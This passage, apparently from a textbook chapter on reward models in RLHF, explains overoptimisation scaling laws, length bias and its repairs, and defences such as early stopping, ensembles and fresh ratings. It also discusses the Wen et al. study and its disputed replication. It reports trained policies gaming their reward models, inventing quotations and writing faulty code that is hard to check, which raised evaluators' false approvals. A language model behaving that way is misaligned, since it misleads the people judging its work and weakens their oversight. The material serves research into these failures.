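The beneficial errors give a mediocre answer too low a score. Shang and colleagues simulate a case in which the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the policy starts by writing the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time, its average reward is −0.44, so the best answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.014 and the mediocre answer's at 0.372, about 26 times as fast. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average is −0.98, so the best answer's logit grows at 0.020 while the mediocre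 one's shrinks. In the simulations, policies trained on the correct rewards stalled on the mediocre answer, while those trained on the wrong rewards went straight to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

The proof assumes a single prompt, a very simple policy and exact gradients. It also assumes that the mediocre answer and the best answer are unrelated. If they are similar enough, learning the mediocre one helps the policy learn the best one, and underrating the mediocre one can keep the policy from ever reaching the best. Developers would find it hard to exploit beneficial errors, since they would first have to know which answers are mediocre.

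Shang and colleagues trained a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting with a verb. When the model got half credit for meeting one constraint, it sometimes learned only the easier one. When it got credit only for meeting both, it could learn both, but in about half of the runs it learned neither.

On this account, length bias looks like a harmful error because the initial policy already writes many answers somewhat longer than necessary. A biased reward model scores these answers above average, so training can favour them from the start.

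Shang and colleagues also propose a harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every losing answer scores below the policy's average. To test it, they trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and measured the improvement with another reward model in place of the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Both measures did much worse when computed on RewardBench 2 prompts instead of the training prompts.

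Both measures failed to predict the results of training with one reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, which ranked 82.8% of the comparisons correctly. Used to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it lowered the stand-in for the true reward by 1.95, while the other twelve raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. Used to train OLMo-2-1B-SFT, it gave the largest improvement of all 13. A number that describes only the reward model can't predict both outcomes. Harm-aware accuracy also takes the policy into account, but it was 85.0% for the failed pairing, higher than for four of the reward models that helped.

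### Taking length out of the reward

Singhal and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the correlation between reward and length. One was to discard pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. This worked well on Stack, where the correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the new policy wrote shorter answers than the initial one and beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT the correlation also disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, so an imbalance between longer and shorter winners can't have been its only cause. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward made training fail on two of the three datasets.

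Later methods try to separate length from quality inside the reward model. ODIN (2024) trains one output to track length and another to be independent of it, and uses only the second to train the policy. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) reports that preserving the mix of features people prefer throughout training shortened answers more than a length penalty did.

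*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports the largest effect. It rescales rewards in GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. Standard GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With rescaling, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, rose from 77.2 to 92.8. This is strong evidence that chat scores can improve without longer answers, though they may not reflect other changes in the model.

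Lamparth and colleagues found such a change. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using the Skywork reward model that ranks first in the RewardBench 2 table, and subtracted up to 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. The table compares their runs with no penalty and with the largest penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
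| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without a penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the level of the initial policy, so the penalty must have caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which training exploits another bias after a repair removes the first. A simpler explanation may be that the length penalty removed hedges directly because they add words, regardless of how the reward model scores confidence. In either case, a developer who checked only length would have considered the repair a success.

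They also retested a published correction that estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the trend. When they pooled answers to all the prompts in a chat benchmark, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n sampling chooses between answers to the same prompt, and in that comparison the correction made the four strongest reward models favour shorter answers. In three of them, this bias was stronger than their original bias towards longer answers. On a mathematics test, all five favoured longer answers after the correction, and one reward model's best-of-n accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

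Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs for various biases and found that the reported results were not enough to rule out substitution for any of them. They also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can rule it out, even if the true reward of every answer is known, because the same repaired reward model can help one initial policy and harm another. They propose using the repaired reward to train or sample from at least two different policies, then measuring the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers.

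The list should include sycophancy because sycophantic answers can be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a personal dispute. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could favour them. In the GRPO experiment, sycophancy didn't change significantly. The check covers only the features a developer thinks to measure, so training may still exploit others.

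## A simulated rater: how optimisation widens reward-model error

A reward model that predicts raters' choices well can still fail when a policy trains hard against it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) showed this with real raters. The researchers used RLHF to train language models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They varied the KL penalty to produce policies that had optimised an early version of the reward model to different degrees. Paid labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those the posters had written themselves.

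Light optimisation produced summaries that labellers liked better. With further optimisation, their approval fell while the reward model's predictions of it kept rising, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. Approval peaked before the KL divergence reached 250 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), by which point the text had degenerated. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" All eight samples in the paper contain three question marks in a row, the phrase "negatively effecting" and the misspelling "thoght", but they still convey roughly what each post was about.

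This is overoptimisation, which means training past the point where the learned reward keeps rising but the measure it stands for falls. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An overoptimised policy scores well on new prompts too, but the score no longer measures what people want. Labellers judged the Reddit summaries, so the gap that opened between the learned reward and the human reward was reward-model error.

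Measuring this gap with people takes many ratings. The final 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers on 69.7% of pairs of summaries from a policy that had only imitated human summaries, but on 62.3% of pairs from a policy trained with RLHF. This drop could reflect growing reward-model error, or the second policy's summaries may just have been harder to tell apart, since the labellers' agreement with one another also fell, from 70.8% to about 60%.

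### Replacing the rater with a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human ratings by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the rater. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers held back 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

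They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with both reward models. They set the initial policy's average gold score to 0 and measured gold scores in standard deviations. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty.

The table shows best-of-n sampling on one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a proxy of 12 million parameters.

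| Answers sampled | Answer the proxy scored highest | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled paragraph about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score can't fall as the sample grows, because the earlier answers are still available. The gold score rises and falls irregularly on a single prompt, but its average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

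### Two laws and where they peak

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-n sampling, Stiennon and colleagues' formula gives this divergence directly:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score follows one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

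$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. Both depend on the reward model and the method.

The researchers found the formulas for these curves by trying different ones on the data rather than deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for samples of up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be exact near the start of its curve, where the slope is infinite.

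The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is $a - 2bd$, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b\log d - b$, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = b\,e^{a/b - 1}$$

As an invented example, take best-of-n sampling with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$.

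| Answers sampled ($n$) | KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten answers. The gain falls to zero at $d = 4$, twice the distance at which it peaks, and beyond that the selected answers are worse than ones picked at random.

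For reinforcement learning, suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$. The gain in gold score then peaks at 1.36 when $d = 2.72$ (a KL divergence of 7.4) and falls back to zero at $d = 7.39$ (a KL divergence of about 55). Under this law, the gain always returns to zero at $e$ times the distance at which it peaks.

The same KL divergence can represent different amounts of optimisation in best-of-n sampling and PPO. Best-of-n sampling only selects among answers generated by the initial policy, so the divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$. PPO changes the policy at every step, and some of those changes affect neither score. Without a penalty, its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning uses about ten times as much KL divergence as best-of-n sampling.

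The two methods look more alike when you plot the gold score against the proxy score, although PPO reached a higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues found something similar with real labellers, who judged best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally good when the summaries had the same average learned reward.

### Why selection on noise isn't enough

Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score $\hat X$ is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow a bell curve. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold score of an answer with proxy score $\hat x$ is

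$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the gold scores have a variance of 3 and the noise a variance of 1, the fraction is 0.75. An answer that scores 4 points above average has an expected gold score only 3 points above average, because high scores tend to reflect favourable noise as well as quality. For an answer that scores 8 points above average, the expected gold score is 6 points above, so the shortfall doubles from 1 point to 2.

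But the gold score still rises with the proxy score, because the fraction is always positive. Noise of this kind makes the gold curve less steep but can't make it fall. Since the measured gold scores did fall, the reward models must have made some other kind of error.

A few large errors in a reward model can cancel the gains from optimisation. Suppose a reward model scores answers perfectly except for one in a thousand, which is of average quality but scores higher than any correctly scored answer. It would still rank 99.9% of random pairs correctly. If true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 10 answers has an average true quality of 1.5, and the highest-scoring of 100 averages 2.3. With 1,000 answers, the average falls to 1.2, because the sample contains an overrated answer 63% of the time. With 10,000, the sample almost always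 contains one, and the average is close to zero.

Gao and colleagues think the fall in their experiments comes mainly from answers unlike those the reward model trained on, such as answers so long that extra length no longer helps. They link noise to the shortfall in $a$ and these unfamiliar answers to $b$. This interpretation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

### What moves the peak

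Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. In the reinforcement-learning runs, $a$ hardly depended on the proxy's size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. If $a$ is 1, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak gain from 1.36 to 1.79 and the KL divergence at the peak from 7.4 to 20.

More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons was less effective than adding new ones. The average test loss was 0.684 for proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons four times and 0.655 for those trained on 8,000 different comparisons once, compared with 0.693 for random guessing.

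The gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher gold score. The comparison covered only these two sizes, so it is weak evidence about the far larger models that developers train today.

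At any given KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had a higher proxy score than policies trained without one, but about the same gold score. The penalty stopped the policy from moving further, much as ending the run early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Lambert calls the KL penalty the main tool against overoptimisation in practice. Both can be right, since a penalty that stops the policy near its peak gold score is useful even if it doesn't raise that peak.

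Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and related methods degrade in a similar way when the policy moves far from the initial one. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) found, in a summarisation experiment with a gold reward model, that the performance of such methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the training data and then got worse as the KL divergence grew.

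### How far a given dataset lets the policy move

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how $a$ and $b$ depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a law for how the gain depends on it. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the largest KL divergence the developer allows, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the gold reward. Let $p$ be the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that the average gain in gold reward can't exceed

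$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The two terms in the minimum are separate limits on the gain. With a KL budget of $K$, the gain can't exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even if the developer knows the value of every answer. The other limit comes from the data. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and nothing is known about the rest. The best of $N$ independent draws from a bell curve is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average, so even a perfect ranking of the relevant answers gives only a limited gain. Aouad and colleagues construct cases in which the gain grows at the same rate as the bound.

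They tested the data term with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. A small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 user prompts, and the gold model compared them in 300,000 pairs. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then ran best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached.

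The table shows how well four formulas fitted these peaks for the smallest proxy. An $R^2$ of 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Assumed growth of the peak gain | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

These results are strong evidence that extra comparisons bring sharply diminishing returns. They barely distinguish the proposed law from plain $\log M$, although the proposed law predicted significantly better for the two larger proxies. When noise made about a third of the labels differ from the gold model's preference, the proposed law's $R^2$ was still at least 0.947.

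The practical rule is to increase the KL budget by the same amount as $\log(pM)$ increases. With a smaller budget, the developer gives up gains that the data could support, and with a larger one, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies about 0.69 nats more, which for best-of-n sampling means roughly doubling $n$. A 500-fold increase, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, adds only 6.2 nats. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, that increase in comparisons would raise the gain by about 40%.

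A developer can use the rule to adjust a budget but not to choose the first one, because nobody knows the right value of $p$. With 100,000 comparisons, $\log(pM)$ is 11.5 if every answer is relevant to every prompt and 6.9 if 1% are. The developer would have to measure the peak at least once and adjust the budget from there.

The proof also doesn't explain why gold reward falls. In the cases Aouad and colleagues construct, the proxy is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, so optimising it never lowers the expected gold reward, and the gain levels off. Actual reward models are worse estimates. The experiments only involved selecting or reweighting answers that a fixed model had already written. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work, so the rule is untested for PPO.

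### What the simulated rater leaves out

The gold model replaces the human raters in these simulations, so evaluation error is zero by construction. The natural answer to the riddle is a sponge, but the gold model scored it at 0.48 and the definition of a pothole at 0.55. Because the simulation treats the gold score as the truth, it counts the pothole as the better answer and a proxy that ranked it first as correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object as an example of the missing error.

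The same caution applies to the results about model size and data. A larger reward model trained on more comparisons copies the rater more closely, and if the raters are real people, it also copies the mistakes they share.

The simulation may understate reward-model error. The gold model and the proxies are versions of the same kind of language model, so their scores probably agree more than a reward model's and a person's would. Gao and colleagues also warn that their laws may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which they didn't expect their own policies to be able to do. But Stiennon and colleagues found the same rise and fall with people, so it isn't just a product of the simulation.

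### Stopping before the peak has passed

The simplest defence is to stop optimising early, and the stopping point doesn't need to be very precise because the gain changes little near its peak. In the invented best-of-n example, the gain is highest at 147 answers, but any number from 25 to 1,400 gives at least 93% of that gain.

The peak is hard to locate because the proxy score keeps rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that under best-of-n sampling, the average true reward has at most one turning point as $n$ grows, so once it has risen and begun to fall, it won't rise again. A developer can therefore score one set of answers with both the proxy and a more trustworthy judge, then calculate the best $n$ from those scores. The proof requires a fixed initial policy, so it doesn't cover PPO.

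A gentler version of best-of-n sampling picks high-scoring answers more often but doesn't always take the top one. In a synthetic test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, the proxy was accurate except in the top 5% of its scores, where a higher score meant a worse answer. When choosing among about 50 or more answers, the gentler method with well-chosen settings achieved a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n sampling. In more realistic tests, some proxies were so poor that it was best to ignore them.

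This calibration is only as reliable as the judge it uses. If human raters are the judge, it can be used to locate the peak of their approval, but their approval may rise while the true reward falls.

Lambert describes a check used by Anthropic that takes fewer resources. Researchers split the comparisons in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against only one of the two models. When the models' scores for the policy's outputs diverge, the policy has probably begun to exploit errors peculiar to the model it was optimised against. Like a held-out test, the check misses errors that both models learned from the same raters.

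### Averaging several reward models

Another defence is an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines. As with human raters, averaging their scores reduces the errors the models make independently but not the errors they share.

The variance formula shows how much averaging can help with noise. Suppose the gold scores and a single model's noise each have a variance of 1. Each extra point of proxy score then brings 0.5 points of gold score. Averaging five models with independent noise cuts the noise variance to 0.2 and raises the gain to 0.83 points. If half of the noise variance is common to all five, averaging cuts it only to 0.6, and the gain is 0.63 points. Even an unlimited number of such models would raise the gain to only 0.67 points.

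The same holds for the rare, badly overrated answers that make the gold score fall. Reward models that share training comparisons and a base model are likely to overrate the same ones. Aouad and colleagues cite an ensemble study whose title includes its conclusion that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

### Collecting fresh ratings

Ensembles still rely on old comparisons. Developers can instead pause training from time to time, ask people to rate the policy's new outputs, and fit a new reward model. This deals directly with unfamiliar answers, because the new reward model learns from the kind of text the policy now writes.

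Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement-learning law to estimate the benefit. Suppose the policy travels a total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds of equal length, with a new reward model for each round. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

Fresh ratings therefore add $b\,d\log k$ to the gold score. In the invented case with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, a single run to $d = 7.39$ gains nothing, while four rounds ($k = 4$) over the same distance would gain 5.1.

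That figure is too good to trust, because the same formula puts the highest possible gain from 100 rounds at 136 standard deviations, more than any realistic set of answers could supply. Gao and colleagues say that the result can hold only up to some number of rounds, and they tested neither the formula nor its assumptions. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The formula also assumes that each new round of ratings is correct, because it applies to simulated ratings.

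A policy that keeps writing new outputs can still get worse if its judge stays the same. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), policies wrote new pairs of stories throughout training, and a fixed language model judged them. A larger model, trained to predict which of two stories Reddit users had voted higher, served as the gold judge. One policy's gold rating peaked at 803 Elo points but had fallen to 501 by the end of the main run. On the usual chess scale, the gold judge would prefer the version at the peak to the final one about 85% of the time. Another policy, whose judge had received no special training, finished higher, at 542.

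The first policy's judge was more accurate on human-written stories, agreeing with the gold judge 83.2% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the untrained judge. Raychev and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared two kinds of judge. Those that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on human-written stories, but those that answered immediately trained policies to a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. This finding is less certain than the fall in ratings, because the gold judge also answered immediately and may have shared those judges' biases. A limited follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

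## An experiment that measured all three rewards, and the dispute over it

Wen and colleagues tested how real people respond to a policy that training has pushed towards their approval, something simulated raters can't show. They trained language models with PPO on reading questions and programming problems, then paid people to judge outputs from before and after training. Researchers often cite the study as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. In December 2025, three other researchers who had rerun part of it argued that faults in the set-up had produced much of the effect.

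### What stood for each reward

In the reading task, the policy gets a passage from the QuALITY dataset, a question about it and two possible answers. It must choose one answer and argue for it. QuALITY supplies four answers per question, and Wen and colleagues kept the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. In the programming task, the policy writes a Python solution to a problem from APPS, a collection of algorithmic puzzles.

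| | Reading questions | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 if the chosen answer matches the key | 1 if the program passes every test |
| Learned reward | The score of one of two reward models | 1 if the program passes the two easiest tests |
| Human reward | 1 if the evaluator is more than 50% confident in the answer | 1 if the evaluator is more than 50% confident in the program |
| Evaluators | 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students | 10 students, mainly of computer science and electronic engineering |
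| Time limit | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Pay per judgement | $3 if right, $1.50 if wrong | $1 to $9, depending on accuracy and stated confidence |

The reading task used two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments in an earlier study, which gave them no time limit. The general one was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit a prompt and pick the better of two models' replies.

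No collection of human judgments on programs was large enough to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues used a rule to imitate the raters. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training reward ran only the two tests that the initial policy's programs passed most often. Its results had a correlation of 0.59 with the human evaluators' judgments, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The full test suite's results had a correlation of only 0.49 with those judgments, which means the rule predicted human approval better than correctness did.

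Evaluators of programs could run the code and write their own tests. They earned $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence, $4 for one at 75% and $2 for choosing "unsure". A wrong verdict earned $2 at 75% confidence and $1 at full confidence. Someone who thought the odds were even could expect to earn $5 by answering at full confidence, compared with $2 for choosing "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure", and they warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities. The yes-or-no verdicts are more trustworthy, because evaluators could always expect to earn more by choosing the verdict they thought more likely.

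### More approval without more correctness

Evaluators judged both policies' outputs on 250 questions from each dataset. They didn't know which policy had written an output, and nobody saw the same question twice. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, counting only questions that both policies got wrong.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programs |
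|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| False positive rate before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False positive rate after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a theoretical paper on how reward functions shape policies, reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators were less accurate than chance.

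The figures also show where the extra approval came from. Let $A$ be the share of outputs that evaluators approve, $C$ the share that are correct and $E$ the share that evaluators misjudge. Errors consist of wrong approvals and wrong rejections, and $A - C$ is the first minus the second. The share of all outputs that people wrongly approve is therefore

$$W = \frac{E + A - C}{2}$$

$W$ rose by about 11, 9 and 14 points in the first, second and third experiments, assuming that correctness stayed the same in the first and third and fell by 1.8 points in the second. For programs and for the general reward model, nearly all the extra approval went to wrong outputs. With the task-specific reward model, people also rejected about 5 points more correct answers, so training had made both right and wrong answers harder to judge.

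Wen and colleagues checked whether a few easily misled evaluators accounted for these results. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. The probabilities of average increases this large arising by chance were 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, respectively. The last figure is borderline because it comes from only ten people.

Carelessness isn't a good explanation either. Readers used their full three minutes on both policies. Programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. After a trial round, Wen and colleagues had dropped 10 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers for reasons such as agreeing blindly with the model or submitting verdicts that read like ChatGPT's, so the remaining evaluators were probably more careful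 than typical raters.

### Why the wrong outputs convinced people

Both reading policies invented evidence, but the trained policy's was more persuasive than the initial policy's, which evaluators often found irrelevant or nonsensical. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals. The trained policy answered that this would increase publishers' funds and supported the claim with made-up quotations, one of which put the benefit to the British economy at $1.7 billion a year. The evaluator agreed, citing the statistics.

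The trained policy also argued more consistently, and its errors about cause and effect were less obvious. The initial policy sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. Even real quotations could mislead, because the trained policy picked passages that seemed to support the wrong answer.

In programming, the trained policy's faulty programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the initial policy's usually failed the first. Evaluators also tend to check whether a program might read past the end of a list, and training made that error rarer. The faulty programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators had to rely on their tests. In one case, the trained policy's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests.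 The initial policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the faulty programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but this one did little better than guessing. They concluded that deliberately induced deception is a poor substitute for the unintended kind, so it matters whether their own set-up was ordinary.

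### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, doubt that it was. They had planned to build on the study and began by running its published code for the reading task with the general reward model. They reproduced the simulated part of the result, in which the learned reward rose while accuracy fell. But in each run the trained policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

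They traced this behaviour to the inputs. The code cut each prompt to 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage. When they asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to settle the question, it answered no for about 86% to 88% of the examples. A policy that guessed on these and got all the others right would be correct about 56% or 57% of the time. This is only a rough ceiling, since it relies on GPT-4o's judgement and an incomplete passage may still contain hints. But it leaves little room for correctness to rise above the original policy's 52%.

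The reward model received even less information, only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, with none of the story. An invented example shows what such a model can learn. Suppose that half of all answers are right, whatever the quality of the argument, and that raters who have the passage approve outputs at these rates.

| | Polished argument | Clumsy argument |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 90% | 70% |
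| Wrong answer | 60% | 30% |
| Average, without knowing which answer is right | 75% | 50% |

These raters are too easily impressed, but they still prefer a clumsy right answer to a polished wrong one. If nothing in the question or argument reveals which answer is right, a reward model without the passage can fit only the bottom row, which gives 25 points for polish and none for correctness. The robot hand's evaluators misjudged it because they saw too little, whereas here the reward model lacked information that the raters had.

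The programming task had milder faults. The experiment's code shortened the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited solutions to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to check, but they didn't run a corrected version.

### What the corrected experiment isolates

For the reading task with the general reward model, they made three changes. Both the policy and the reward model received the full story. Llama-3.1-8B replaced Llama-2-7B, which can't take in more than 4,096 tokens. The new prompts had the policy reason before choosing an answer and described a check that marks which of the policy's quotations match the story word for word.

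| Model and prompts | Access to the story | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Shortened for the policy, withheld from the reward model | About 52% | About 50% |
| New | Full for both | 49% | 72% |
| New | Shortened for the policy, withheld from the reward model | Not reported | Near chance |

The last two rows use the same model and prompts and differ only in whether the training stories were shortened. Training on full stories greatly improved accuracy, while training on shortened ones left it near chance. This is strong evidence that the original set-up prevented the policy from learning to answer correctly.

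The comparison provides much less evidence about what caused the reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues count a run as reward hacking if the learned reward rises while accuracy falls. By this definition, the hacking was already gone in the last row, where the story was still missing. The new model or the new prompts must therefore have removed it, but no experiment separated those two changes. One run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, which was near the limit of their academic budget. In their summary, they attribute the simulated hacking entirely to the missing story, but their results don't support that, because the hacking did not return when they removed the story again.

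The check on quotations may have affected the results, because invented evidence was one of the main ways the original policy convinced people, and a reward model can penalise it if someone marks the false quotations. Chandna and colleagues included the check because the earlier study that Wen and colleagues were imitating had used it. This makes the set-up more faithful to that study, but it also adds a safeguard that many RLHF runs lack.

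Chandna and colleagues also define reward hacking in a way that doesn't match the claim in dispute. Wen and colleagues reported that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. A policy whose accuracy stays near chance could still learn to argue more convincingly, and only human evaluators could establish whether it had. Chandna and colleagues ran no human study. They think a policy is unlikely to mislead people without first exploiting its reward model. That is reasonable, but it leaves the false positive rates untested.

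They also corrected only one of the three experiments. The task-specific reward model had never seen the stories either, so the same objection very probably applies to it. The objection is weaker for programming. In the version posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, they say they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the effect for programming.

### The reply

The LessWrong version includes a response from the original researchers. They say they deliberately used a flawed reward model to simulate poor supervision. They still consider the deception unintended because they never prompted the policy to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving anyone. They think the reward model's flaws differ enough from those of human evaluators to make the effect on people a separate finding.

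They defend the shortened inputs on the grounds that popular training software routinely truncates text and that many companies can't afford long inputs, even if leading laboratories can. They say withholding the story simulates raters who don't have time to check a long document. They also think that intention is a matter of degree and that it is useful to learn how details such as truncation affect deception.

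The point about time has some merit. At 250 words a minute, a reader gets through roughly a fifth of a 5,000-token passage in three minutes. Even before RLHF, the evaluators misjudged 41% to 43% of answers, not far below the 50% expected from guessing. A judge without the passage is therefore a crude but not absurd model of these evaluators.

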